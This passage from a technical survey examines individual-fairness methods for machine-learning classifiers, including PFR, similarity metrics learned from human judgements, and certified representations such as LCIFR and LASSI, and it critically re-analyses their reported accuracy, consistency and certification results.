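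However, the constraint on V allows a coordinate that is the same for everyone. The one-hot columns for a categorical feature add up to a constant, so giving them equal weights produces such a coordinate. Its eigenvalue is 0, the smallest possible, so the solver would choose it first. COMPAS has 420 one-hot columns in these experiments. A user can avoid the problem by removing redundant columns or by constraining the representations instead of V. Lahoti and colleagues state the constraint in that second form before they derive the solution.

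### Results on admissions, Crime and COMPAS

Lahoti and colleagues trained logistic regression on each representation and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured consistency both between neighbours in the records and between people linked in the graph. To give the competing methods the same information, they added the judgements as extra columns in the training data. Those columns were missing from the test data, so any classifier that had learned to rely on them was at a disadvantage.

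The synthetic data describe 1,000 applicants, each with an academic score and a supplementary score for things like the SAT and essays. Coaching and repeated tests raise the unprotected group's supplementary scores by one standard deviation without improving their ability. Protected applicants therefore have a positive label if their two scores add up to at least 0, while other applicants need a total of at least 1. In place of human judges, two logistic regressions, one for each group, estimated each applicant's chance of a positive label, and pairs in the same quantile counted as similar. The regressions were trained on the labels, so the graph agreed with the labels and gave PFR information about them.

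On these data, PFR had the highest consistency between linked people and the highest AUC, higher even than the original records. AUC rose as γ increased. Lahoti and colleagues credit the links, which bring deserving members of both groups together. But access to the protected attribute could explain much of the gain. The original records used for comparison left out group membership, so logistic regression could not apply a different threshold to each group. PFR must have used group membership, because its plots show two well-separated groups becoming well mixed in two dimensions, which a linear map that only rotates two scores can't do. Logistic regression with group membership as a third feature could have separated the labels perfectly.

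A second version of the data added 200 columns that correlate with the two scores. LFR then had the highest consistency between linked people, but only because the classifier accepted almost everyone. Its AUC was about 0.55. Lahoti and colleagues dismissed this result as degenerate, and PFR did best among the remaining methods.

The Crime and Communities dataset labels each of 1,993 US communities as violent or not. To build the graph, Lahoti and colleagues collected one-to-five-star safety ratings from niche.com, where current and past residents had reviewed about 1,500 of the communities. Only PFR made predictions for linked communities more consistent than the original records did, but it reduced AUC and the consistency of predictions for communities with similar records.

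On COMPAS, PFR was similar to the other representations in both accuracy and consistency between linked people. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that PFR is always best on individual fairness by a substantial margin.

Raising γ increased consistency between linked people on both real datasets and lowered overall AUC by a few percentage points. AUC fell slightly for the unprotected group and rose for the protected group. Lahoti and colleagues describe the remaining AUC as high, but the plots in Lahoti's thesis cover only the range from 0.50 to 0.70. A fall from 0.68 to 0.65, for example, would remove a sixth of the advantage over chance. Overall AUC probably fell because the graph links people with different labels, and individual fairness lowers accuracy when the metric and labels conflict in this way.

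PFR also produced nearly equal rates of positive predictions and nearly equal error rates for the two groups. Lahoti and colleagues find this remarkable because the objective does not mention groups. On COMPAS and the synthetic data, however, the quantile links already contain parity. On Crime, the result is less attractive than it sounds, because 86 per cent of the protected communities are violent and only 35 per cent of the others. Suppose a classifier flags a share t of the violent communities and a share f of the peaceful ones, with the same t and f in both groups. The groups' rates of positive predictions then differ by

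(0.86 − 0.35) × (t − f)

A good classifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has a gap of 41 percentage points. To bring the gap below 5 points, t and f must be within 0.10 of each other, so the classifier can barely distinguish violent communities from peaceful ones.

PFR needed few judgements. On the synthetic data with two scores, judgements on 0.17 per cent of all pairs were enough to reach a consistency of 90 per cent and an AUC of 0.95, though a linear map of so few features has few parameters to fit. On Crime, consistency between linked communities was 59 per cent with a tenth of the judgements and 68 per cent with all of them, and using 30 to 40 per cent of the judgements gave nearly the same consistency as using all of them. Even 68 per cent is modest. If the predictions are yes-or-no decisions, nearly a third of linked pairs received different ones, and tossing a coin for each community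 would give a consistency of 50 per cent.

### Whose judgements count

Only one of the three graphs, the one for Crime, comes from human judgements. Lahoti and colleagues warn that it may favour African-American neighbourhoods, because residents tend to see their own area as safe. Residents also rate only places they know, so four stars in one town may not mean the same as four stars in another.

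For COMPAS, the graph comes from the commercial tool's risk scores. Lahoti and colleagues argue that a human judge could hardly compare African-American defendants with others without importing historical bias, so they ranked each group by its scores and matched the quantiles. This removes any bias that shifts a whole group's scores, but not errors within a group. If the tool overrates the risk of young people, both rankings will contain that error. The matching also does not account for the difference in base rates of rearrest, which are 55 and 41 per cent in this version of the data. Even if both rankings were perfect, 14 per cent of the quantiles would link people who were arrested again to people who were not.

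PFR also assumes that judges agree. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, drop this assumption and let the people affected by a decision define fairness. For each pair, a participant can require equal treatment, require that one person do at least as well as the other, or require nothing. The algorithm searches for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations below a limit, weighting each violation by the share of participants who object to it. It produces a classifier for one task rather than a reusable representation. In a study with 43 people on COMPAS data, participants' views of fairness varied greatly, as did the degree to which those views conflicted with accuracy. A small fraction of the requirements caused most of that conflict.

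People may reject the premise that similar defendants should receive similar predictions. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 14 pairs of defendants with similar criminal histories to 234 US participants with bachelor's degrees. In each pair, a model had rated one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants who saw only the criminal histories called the different ratings fair in 54 per cent of cases. The figure was 56 per cent when they also saw race, 54 per cent with sex and 58 per cent with age, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity metric should include age and sex but not race. They base this distinction on participants' written reasons and on legal arguments, since the ratings don't support it.

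How a person's features are recorded may matter as much as which features are included. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) examines whether people compare individuals by a feature's total or by how it changes over time. Two defendants with ten arrests each look identical if only the total counts, even if one has had no arrests for years.

### Learning a metric from people

Another approach is to fit a similarity metric to people's judgements and apply it to everyone. Most such work uses a Mahalanobis distance, which extends the weighted distance to combinations of features. This distance could treat a score of 1,300 points in one group like 1,350 in another, provided the records include the group. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) treats learning the metric as a first step, after which a separate method trains a fair model.

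Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 former jurors to rate how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend, and treated defendants with similar ratings as similar people. They then tested metrics on triplets, in which defendant a should be closer to b than to c. Judged against the COMPAS tool's scores, ordinary Euclidean distance was wrong on 40 per cent of all triplets and learned metrics on 38 to 39 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the objection to feature distances is well founded, but the learned metrics were hardly better. The jurors' bail decisions also differed widely. Some jurors would have granted bail to none of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while one would have granted it to 76.5 per cent of them.

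People find it easier to say which of two people is more similar to a third than to put a number on similarity. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, uses a limited number of questions to approximate the metric of a human arbiter, whom she assumes to have no explicit biases. Her method needs some numerical answers and error-free comparisons. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need only comparisons and allow for mistakes. In their model, the probability that a judge considers person i closer to j than to k is

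1 / (1 + exp(d²(x_i, x_j) − d²(x_i, x_k)))

If the squared distances are 1 and 2, the judge picks the closer person 73 per cent of the time. The algorithm searches for the metric that makes the observed answers most likely. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimated metric approaches the true one as the number of people grows.

The tests used only simulated answers. Neural networks trained to be fair under the learned metric had fairness scores within 1 per cent of their scores under the true metric. The score compares a model's error on a person with its error on a similar person chosen to make the model do badly, so a constant prediction would get the ideal value under any metric. The number of questions is also a problem, since the synthetic tests used about 840,000 answers for 120 people and half of all possible triplets.

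*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), the newest study, separates the question of which defendants are similar from the question of how much their risk scores may differ. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American and 500 pairs of white COMPAS defendants without seeing race. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents then judged whether gaps between the risk scores of similar defendants were acceptable. The largest acceptable gap was typically 0.039 for Black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents, but the difference could be due to chance.

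Shah trained models with these limits and with a looser limit of 0.10, then checked all of them against the panels' limits. He also moved all the looser model's scores towards 0.5. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the label, and always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs over the limit | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
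| Trained with a limit of 0.10 | 0.681 | 22.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with the panels' limits | 0.672 | 3.4% | 0.218 |
| First model, score gaps halved | 0.681 | 2.0% | 0.224 |
| First model, score gaps cut to a tenth | 0.681 | 0.0% | 0.244 |

Training with the panels' limits lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Shrinking the scores removed every violation without lowering accuracy, but it made the probabilities almost useless. These figures reflect the effect of the numerical limits more than the effect of the judgements, because the features in this test differed from those the annotators had seen.

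Satisfying two panels that disagree can require much larger changes to scores than satisfying either panel alone. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. One panel considers the first and second person similar, and also the third and fourth. Another panel pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. Either panel's standard can be met without moving any score by more than 0.10. Meeting both standards links all five people in a chain, so the first and last scores may differ by only 0.20, and some scores have to move by 0.40.

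## Representations with proofs of individual fairness

Certified individual fairness is a proof that everyone defined as similar to a given person receives the same decision as that person, including people who have never applied. A consistency score is an average over the people in a dataset, so an applicant can learn little from it about whether similar people got a different decision.

Ruoss and colleagues built LCIFR, the first method for learning representations that allow proofs of individual fairness. McNamara and colleagues had earlier bounded the share of randomly chosen pairs whose treatment could differ too much, but a person can't use that bound to find out whether their own case is among the exceptions.

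### Similarity as a logical rule

In LCIFR, the regulator defines similarity with a logical rule instead of a distance. For any two records, the rule φ(x, x′) is either true or false. Ruoss and colleagues tested five kinds:

- Noise rule: the categories match, and no numerical feature differs by more than 0.3 standard deviations.
- Category rule: the records are identical except for certain categories, such as gender on Adult or race on COMPAS.
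- Combined rule: those categories may differ, and the numerical features may differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations.
- Threshold rule: the tolerance depends on a feature's level. On Adult, two people under 37 are similar if their ages differ by less than 2.6 years, and two people over 37 if they differ by less than 5.3.
- Quantile rule: two students from different racial groups are similar if their grades give them nearly the same rank within their own groups.

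People can read and debate such a rule more easily than a list of learned weights, but the rule has a sharp cutoff. On Adult, 0.3 standard deviations of age is about four years, so a certificate under the noise rule does not cover an otherwise identical person who is five years older.

### From a search for violations to a proof

Training pulls similar people together. Let S(x) be the set of all possible records similar to x. For each person, the program searches S(x) for a record x′ whose representation is too far away, and then adjusts the encoder to reduce the penalty

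max(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ − δ, 0)

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and δ is a distance agreed between producer and consumer. If δ is 0.1 and the search finds a similar person 0.3 away, the penalty is 0.2. The full objective is

L = L_C + γ L_F

L_F is the average penalty, and L_C is the loss of a classifier that the producer trains alongside the encoder to keep the representation useful. LCIFR therefore needs labels, as LFR does.

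A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists, because S(x) usually contains infinitely many records. After training, the producer therefore calculates the exact radius for each person:

ε = the maximum of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ over all x′ in S(x)

This is possible because the encoder is a small neural network in which each hidden unit outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs. A yes-or-no variable for each unit indicates which of the two it outputs, and once those variables are fixed, everything else is linear. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs can then find the maximum. The encoders of LFR and iFair contain exponentials, which such a solver can't represent exactly. Ruoss and colleagues left other fair representations out of their experiments because these either define similarity differently or are hard to certify efficiently.

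The producer gives the bank each person's representation z = f(x) and radius ε. The bank needs neither the original record nor the similarity rule. It only has to prove that its decision h is the same everywhere in the box of radius ε around z. The theorem is:

If h(z′) = h(z) for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε, then h(f(x′)) = h(f(x)) for every x′ in S(x).

Every similar person's representation lies in the box by the definition of ε, and the bank has shown that the decision is constant there, so they all receive the same decision.

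For logistic regression, the bank's check reduces to a formula. Suppose the score is s(z) = Σ_j w_j z_j + b, and the bank accepts people with scores above 0. Within the box, the score can change by at most ε Σ_j |w_j|, so a person gets a certificate when

|s(z)| > ε Σ_j |w_j|

With weights of 1 and −2 and a radius of 0.1, the score can change by up to 0.3. An applicant with a score of 0.5 gets a certificate, but one with a score of 0.2 does not.

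Some people fail the check even though everyone similar to them gets the same decision, because the box also contains points that don't represent any similar person. Suppose a person's representation is (0, 0), and those of similar people lie on the line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). A bank that accepts everyone whose coordinates sum to more than −0.5 accepts them all, since their coordinates sum to 0. But the box has radius 1, so it includes (−1, −1), which the bank would reject, and the person gets no certificate. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of people whom the classifier treats like everyone similar to them.

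LCIFR also requires the bank to train a classifier that resists small changes in the representation. A referee who reviewed Ruoss and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS contrasted this with representations for group fairness, which let the consumer train any classifier in the usual way. In Ruoss and colleagues' experiments, the special training raised the certified share by at most about 7 percentage points with logistic regression. With a neural network on Health, it raised the share from 34 to 70.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A flexible classifier trained in the usual way can therefore lose much of the individual fairness that the encoder provides, though with LCIFR the bank would discover this through its own check.

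### Accuracy and certified share

The baseline in the table is the same kind of encoder and classifier with γ = 0. Law School contains applications to 25 US law schools. On Health, the label is now a high score on the Charlson index, a predictor of ten-year mortality. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. All figures except γ are percentages.

| Rule | Dataset | γ | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, baseline | Certified, LCIFR | Constant prediction |
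|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adult | 10 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 59.0 | 97.8 | 75.4 |
| Noise | COMPAS | 1 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 32.1 | 79.0 | 55.6 |
| Category | Adult | 10 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 100 | 75.4 |
| Category | Law School | 0.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 25.6 | 51.1 | 73.7 |
| Combined | German Credit | 10 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 95.5 | 71.0 |
| Combined | Health | 1 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 24.7 | 97.3 | 68.0 |
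| Combined | Law School | 0.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 11.6 | 28.9 | 73.7 |

On Adult, the noise rule lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the baseline's advantage over a constant prediction. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.5 to 70.9 per cent. Together, the two measures imply that the share of high earners correctly identified fell from about 58 to 50 per cent while the share for everyone else stayed just over 90 per cent, so the whole loss in accuracy was among high earners.

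The certificates on German Credit are nearly worthless, because nearly everyone received one only as a result of the classifier accepting nearly everyone. Its accuracy was 70.0 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for accepting everyone, and its balanced accuracy was 49.8 per cent, slightly worse than chance. The test set contains 200 people, 142 of them with a positive label, so both scores are possible only if the classifier rejected four people, three of whom were creditworthy.

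The best result was on the Health dataset, where the certified share rose by more than 70 percentage points, accuracy did not change, and balanced accuracy fell only from 77.2 to 76.5 per cent.

On Law School, accuracy did not fall under the combined rule, but LCIFR certified fewer than three in ten students. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the low γ of 0.1, which barely enforces the rule. Even under the category rule, LCIFR certified only 51.1 per cent of students. Deleting race and gender would have allowed all of them to be certified, because records that differ only in those features would become identical. Ruoss and colleagues did not test deletion, so their results under the category rule don't show that LCIFR improves on it. The noise and combined rules are a better test, since deletion alone doesn't guarantee equal treatment under them.

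The size of S(x) also affects how many records can be certified. Under the noise rule, a linear score with weights a_i on the scaled numerical features can change by up to 0.3 × Σ_i |a_i|, which tends to grow with the number of such features. The Crime records are almost entirely numerical, and the baseline certified only 7.4 per cent of communities under the noise rule. It certified 78.3 per cent under the category rule, which ignores only the state.

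Under the threshold rule on Law School, Ruoss and colleagues report a rise in accuracy from 84.3 to 86.9 per cent, with a balanced accuracy of 74.3 per cent. This gain can't be right. In their test set, 26.3 per cent of labels are positive, so a classifier with that balanced accuracy can be at most 86.5 per cent accurate.

### The weight γ

A second referee complained that the results depended heavily on γ. Ruoss and colleagues then varied it on Crime, under the combined rule:

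| γ | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 62.8% |
| 20 | 50.8% | 100% |

Up to γ = 5, certification did not reduce accuracy. Raising γ from 5 to 10, the value used in the main experiments, lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the certified share by 1.5 points, so a lower γ would have made LCIFR look better on this dataset. At γ = 20, every community got the same prediction and a certificate. Like consistency, the certified share has the weakness that a constant prediction gets a perfect score. Ruoss and colleagues advise producers to raise γ until accuracy on validation data falls below what they need.

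### Transfer to new tasks on Health

To test LCIFR on tasks unknown to the producer, Ruoss and colleagues removed the patients' condition groups from the Health records and added a reconstruction loss to the objective. They trained the encoder for the mortality index under the combined rule, then trained classifiers to predict the five most common condition groups from the representation. The third column is calculated from the shares of positive labels.

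| Task (dataset's code) | Accuracy | Points above a constant prediction | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 73.7% | 11.8 | 86.1% |
| METAB3 | 75.4% | 10.3 | 93.6% |
| ARTHSPIN | 75.4% | 7.5 | 93.7% |
| Mortality index (original task) | 73.8% | 5.8 | 96.9% |
| NEUMENT | 73.8% | 2.4 | 97.1% |
| RESPR4 | 72.4% | −0.1 | 98.4% |

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the representation transfers well. For the first three condition groups, the classifiers clearly beat a constant prediction and most patients still got a certificate. But the less a classifier improves on a constant prediction, the larger the share of patients who get a certificate. The experiment has no baseline with γ = 0, so it doesn't show how much fairness reduces accuracy on the new tasks. On the original task, accuracy was 6.9 points lower than in the main experiment. The missing condition groups and the reconstruction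 loss could each explain part of that drop.

### LASSI: similar faces

LCIFR can't handle photographs. Its solver works only on small networks, and its rules compare recorded features, but no simple rule about pixels can express that two pictures show the same face with different skin tones. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) solves both problems with a method called LASSI.

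They define similarity with Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers, its code, and can convert the code back into exactly the same image. Subtracting the average code of faces without pale skin from the average code of faces with it gives a direction a. The faces similar to one with code c are those with the codes

c + t·a, for t between −1 and 1

As t changes, the decoded image appears to show the same person with lighter or darker skin. During training, the program samples ten faces from this line and penalises the encoder for the one whose representation lies farthest from the original's.

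The proof uses randomised smoothing, which replaces the exact solver with random noise. The producer adds noise to t thousands of times and releases the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. A statistical bound then gives a radius r₁ around this centre that covers the smoothed representations of all similar faces. The consumer's classifier decides by a vote among noisy copies of the representation. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer at most p_B, the outcome of the vote stays the same within a radius of

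r₂ = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 5.8. A face gets a certificate if r₁ is smaller than r₂. Because both radii rest on random samples, the certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent, not with certainty.

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 photographs of celebrities. The baseline is the same model without the fairness penalty.

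| Prediction | Attributes varied | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, baseline | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | skin tone | 86.3% | 85.9% | 0.6% | 98.0% |
| Smiling | makeup | 86.3% | 85.6% | 0.4% | 91.3% |
| Smiling | skin tone, age, hair colour | 86.2% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
| Earrings | skin tone | 81.3% | 85.0% | 24.3% | 98.5% |

The baseline's certified share of 0.6 per cent makes it look far less fair than it was. When Peychev and colleagues checked the two ends of each line, the baseline gave both the same answer as the original face in 78.4 per cent of cases, and LASSI did so in 99.6 per cent. LASSI improved the treatment of similar faces by about 21 points on this check, and much of the rise in certified share came from its decisions being easier to prove constant.

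The small gap in accuracy also understates the total loss from this approach. An ordinary image classifier trained on the photographs recognised smiles with 90.9 per cent accuracy, and a network trained on Glow's codes with 87.2 per cent. Working with Glow's codes thus lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and the fairness penalty lowered it by only another 0.4. When Peychev and colleagues trained the encoder without labels, the loss grew for some tasks. For recognising an open mouth, accuracy was 81.5 per cent with skin tone as the varied attribute, compared with 89.6 per cent for a network trained on the codes.

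A LASSI certificate covers only the variations that its generative model, Glow, can produce, so it can miss realistic changes to a face. Real photographs of one person with different skin tones don't exist, so Peychev and colleagues checked for such gaps using computer-generated objects, each pictured from 15 angles. LASSI certified 81.3 per cent of the test images. In 0.3 per cent of cases, the classifier gave different answers for the same object at different angles, and none of those images had a certificate.

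### Certifying every possible applicant

LCIFR and LASSI certify one person at a time. Under the noise rule, extending their guarantee to every possible person would be too strict. Any two applicants with the same categorical features can be linked by a chain of imaginary applicants, each similar to the next. If all of them had certificates, they would all get the same decision, so the classifier could not use any numerical feature. LCIFR can certify 97.8 per cent of people in the Adult test set because few of them are close to the cut-off.

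*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this by certifying the model's output instead of a yes-or-no decision. It proves that the outputs for any two similar inputs differ by no more than a set amount. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that a guarantee for all inputs also constrains how the model treats absurd cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan, so it certifies fairness over distributions of realistic people instead.

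Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for a guarantee that covers every possible input and needs no check after training. They train the classifier itself rather than a representation, and define two people as similar only if they are identical apart from the sensitive attribute. The chain argument doesn't apply under this definition, because similar people never differ in a numerical feature such as income.

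A verification program first proves that a network with tiny random weights is fair, which is easy because the network has learned almost nothing. Training starts from this network. On Adult, COMPAS, Health and Law School, the starting network was exactly as accurate as a constant prediction. Training randomly replaces some people's sensitive attribute with another value, a technique known as randomised response. Zhang and Sun choose the probability of replacement so that the updates to the relevant weights average to zero.

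Zhang and Sun's proof does not establish their conclusion that the finished network is certifiably fair. They prove only that a fair network is "expected to be" fair after one update, and updates that are zero on average can still add up. If a weight on gender starts at 0 and each update randomly moves it up or down by 0.01, it is typically about 1 away from 0 after 10,000 updates. They show that larger samples make large deviations less likely, but ruling them out would require verifying the finished network. When they tested the trained networks on real records, changing the sensitive attribute never changed a decision.

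They compared accuracy, in per cent, on nine combinations of dataset and attribute, including these five:

| Dataset (attribute) | No constraint | LCIFR | Correct-By-Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 83.30 | 83.10 | 83.23 |
| German Credit (age) | 75.50 | 74.50 | 75.50 |
| COMPAS (race) | 72.53 | 66.37 | 67.75 |
| Health (gender) | 80.70 | 80.90 | 80.70 |
| Law School (gender) | 84.41 | 84.40 | 84.40 |
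| Mean of all nine | 80.84 | 79.90 | 80.17 |

Correct-By-Construction is 0.27 points more accurate than LCIFR on average, and almost all of that difference comes from COMPAS and from German Credit with age. The German Credit test set has 200 people, so one point there is two people. In the other comparisons, the two methods are almost equally accurate. Both are close to the unconstrained network's accuracy except on COMPAS.

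The new method trains about four times faster than LCIFR on Adult, taking 122 seconds instead of 497, but this excludes the 38 minutes needed to verify the starting network. At 0.29 seconds per person, LCIFR would also need about 31 minutes to certify the 6,512 people in Zhang and Sun's test set.

Zhang and Sun also report that LCIFR treated 2,191 people in the Law School test set unfairly, because only 51.1 per cent passed the check. Ruoss and colleagues had published the same percentage as the certified share for the category rule, and their baseline matches the 25.6 per cent that Zhang and Sun give for the unconstrained network. If Zhang and Sun reused these numbers, they counted everyone without a certificate as unfairly treated, although many may have received the same decision as everyone similar to them.

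A more basic objection is that deleting the sensitive attribute satisfies their definition exactly for every possible applicant, without a proof. They did not include deletion in the comparison. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites their method among recent ways to give deep networks provable guarantees of individual fairness, but because their definition of similarity is so narrow, the guarantee alone is no reason to prefer the method to deletion.

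### What a certificate leaves out

An applicant can't check a certificate without access to the model, which a bank usually wants to keep secret. *FairProof* (2024) proposes a way to give each person a certificate while keeping the model confidential. It requires a guarantee that the bank uses the same model for everyone, since a bank could otherwise certify one model and make its decisions with another. In LCIFR, the bank also has to trust the producer. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their approach fails if the producer deliberately learns a discriminatory representation or ignores the similarity rule.

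A valid certificate shows that a decision is fair only under the chosen similarity rule. Under a category rule that allows only race to differ, a bank can reject everyone from a mostly minority postal code and still certify every applicant, because two people who differ only in race have the same postal code. A regulator could add postal code to the features that may differ, but they would first have to recognise it as a proxy for race. Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a careful regulator may build unconscious biases into the rule.

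A certificate also doesn't show whether the decision is right. Ruoss and colleagues note that treating everyone equally badly is compatible with individual fairness. In Fleisher's example, a college rejects every applicant, and each rejection could receive a valid certificate.

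## Tuning, reruns and newer data: how far the reported losses hold

How much accuracy a fair representation appears to lose depends partly on choices that have little to do with the encoder, such as how researchers tune the weights in the objective and which trained models they report.

### Weighted sums and the trade-offs they miss

LFR, iFair, PFR and LCIFR all minimise a weighted sum of losses, in the simplest case L_util + w · L_fair. With w = 2, the producer accepts a rise of up to 2 in the utility loss for every fall of 1 in the fairness loss.

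If every model that training could produce is plotted with L_fair on the horizontal axis and L_util on the vertical axis, models with the same weighted sum of the two losses lie on a straight line with slope −w. Training minimises this sum, which means finding the lowest such line that touches a model. Changing w tilts the line, so trying many weights traces out a trade-off curve. But if part of the curve bulges upwards, the attainable set is not convex. The line then touches the models on either side of the bulge first, so training cannot find the models in between with any weight.

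Zhao and Ng's results on Adult include such a case, reported as scores rather than losses. The middle of their three Pareto-optimal models (λ = 5) has an AUC of 0.877 and a consistency of 0.912. Compared with the model at λ = 0.5, its AUC is 0.0025 lower and its consistency is 0.0116 higher. Raising λ from 5 to 500 lowers AUC by another 0.0034 and raises consistency by another 0.0354.

Suppose a bank picks the model with the highest value of AUC + w × consistency. The middle model beats the first only if w is above 0.22, and it beats the third only if w is below 0.10. No weight satisfies both, so the bank never picks the middle model. As w rises past 0.13, its choice switches from the first model to the third. Zhao and Ng's training still produced the middle model because it minimises log loss and a penalty instead, and the set of attainable values for those has a different shape.

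If a bank sets a minimum consistency of 0.91 instead of a weight and picks the model with the highest AUC among those that meet it, it will choose the middle model (λ = 5). It would do slightly better by using the third model for a random quarter of its batches of applicants and the first model for the rest, which gives an expected consistency of 0.912 and an expected AUC of 0.878.

### Coarse grids, lucky runs and small test sets

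Lahoti and colleagues tried six values between 0 and 100 for each of iFair's two weights, which gives 36 pairs. Multiplying both weights by the same number does not change which encoder minimises the objective, so only their ratio matters. Apart from the pair where both weights are zero, the grid contains only 17 different ratios, with none between 2 and 10. The other pairs repeat these ratios, so they amount to extra random starts.

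Gaps in a tuning grid can lead researchers to overstate the accuracy lost to fairness. On the Crime dataset, LCIFR certified 61.3 per cent of communities at γ = 5 with no loss of accuracy. A researcher who tried only 0, 1 and 10 would have reported a loss of 2.6 percentage points for almost the same certified share.

Tuning for the wrong goal can have a similar effect. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, retested LFR and seven other methods. For each split of the data, they tried 100 random combinations of settings with the fairness term switched off, kept the one with the highest AUC, and reused it at all eleven strengths of the fairness term. Settings chosen without the fairness term may work badly with it, so this procedure may overstate the loss in accuracy at high strengths.

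Reporting the best of several runs inflates the result if the run is chosen by its test score. For normally distributed scores, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If AUC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, this adds about 0.017. Lahoti's program avoids the bias by keeping the run with the lowest training objective, and any producer could do the same. But a single score doesn't show how much the three runs differed.

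Small test sets add more uncertainty. With 200 people, as in some German Credit experiments, an accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Comparing two classifiers on the same people is more precise, but if they disagree about 20 of the 200, the difference between their accuracies still has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Small datasets may also have too little data for a separate validation set. Zhao and Ng used 80 per cent of their survival data, which record how long it takes until an event, for training and 20 per cent for testing, leaving none for choosing settings.

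### How the selection rule changes the winner

The table applies Zemel and colleagues' two selection rules and Lahoti and colleagues' harmonic mean to the iFair results on Census. Discrimination here means the parity gap.

| Rule | Original records | iFair-b | Constant "no" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least discrimination | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0 | Constant "no" |
| Accuracy minus discrimination | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 | Constant "no" |
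| Harmonic mean of AUC and consistency | 0.830 | 0.765 | 0.667 | Original records |

Without the constant prediction, iFair-b would win under the first rule and the original records under the second. If LFR were added, it would win under the third rule, with a harmonic mean of 0.832.

Small changes to the rules can also change the ranking. Under the second rule, iFair-b overtakes the original records if discrimination counts more than 1.5 times as much as accuracy. Edwards and Storkey's comparisons used factors from 0 to 3, which fall on both sides of that threshold. If the harmonic mean uses 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 at chance, instead of AUC, the original records score 0.675, LFR 0.664 and the constant prediction 0, so LFR loses its lead.

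A rule with a stated minimum is easier to interpret. On Census, a bank that wants the highest consistency available with an AUC of at least 0.75 should choose LFR, or iFair-b if an AUC of 0.60 is enough.

### Independent reruns

The largest comparison is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They applied 17 methods, including LFR, to eight prediction tasks and up to seven kinds of classifier, with 50 random splits each. On average across 11 performance measures, the methods caused a statistically significant drop in performance in 53 per cent of cases. They significantly improved group fairness in only 46 per cent, and in 25 per cent both fairness and performance got worse, so a loss of accuracy does not show that a method has improved fairness.

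Chen and colleagues also compare each method with a deliberately crude baseline called Fairea. It replaces a random 10 per cent of the original classifier's predictions with the more common label, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. As the predictions become more uniform, the gaps between groups shrink and accuracy falls. A method is useful only if it achieves a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than this baseline.

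Fairea uses the same logic as the batch lottery that iFair-b failed to beat, but it does not suit individual fairness. If it replaces a random half of all predictions with "no", two similar people who would both have received "yes" get different decisions about half the time. A baseline for consistency has to replace the predictions for a whole batch at once.

Cerrato and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets with 15 random splits. On most datasets, they found roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and group fairness for all eight, though they show it only in plots and give no table of losses. They warn that a weak classifier can look fair because, when the label is correlated with the group, predicting the label badly also tends to mean treating the groups more alike.

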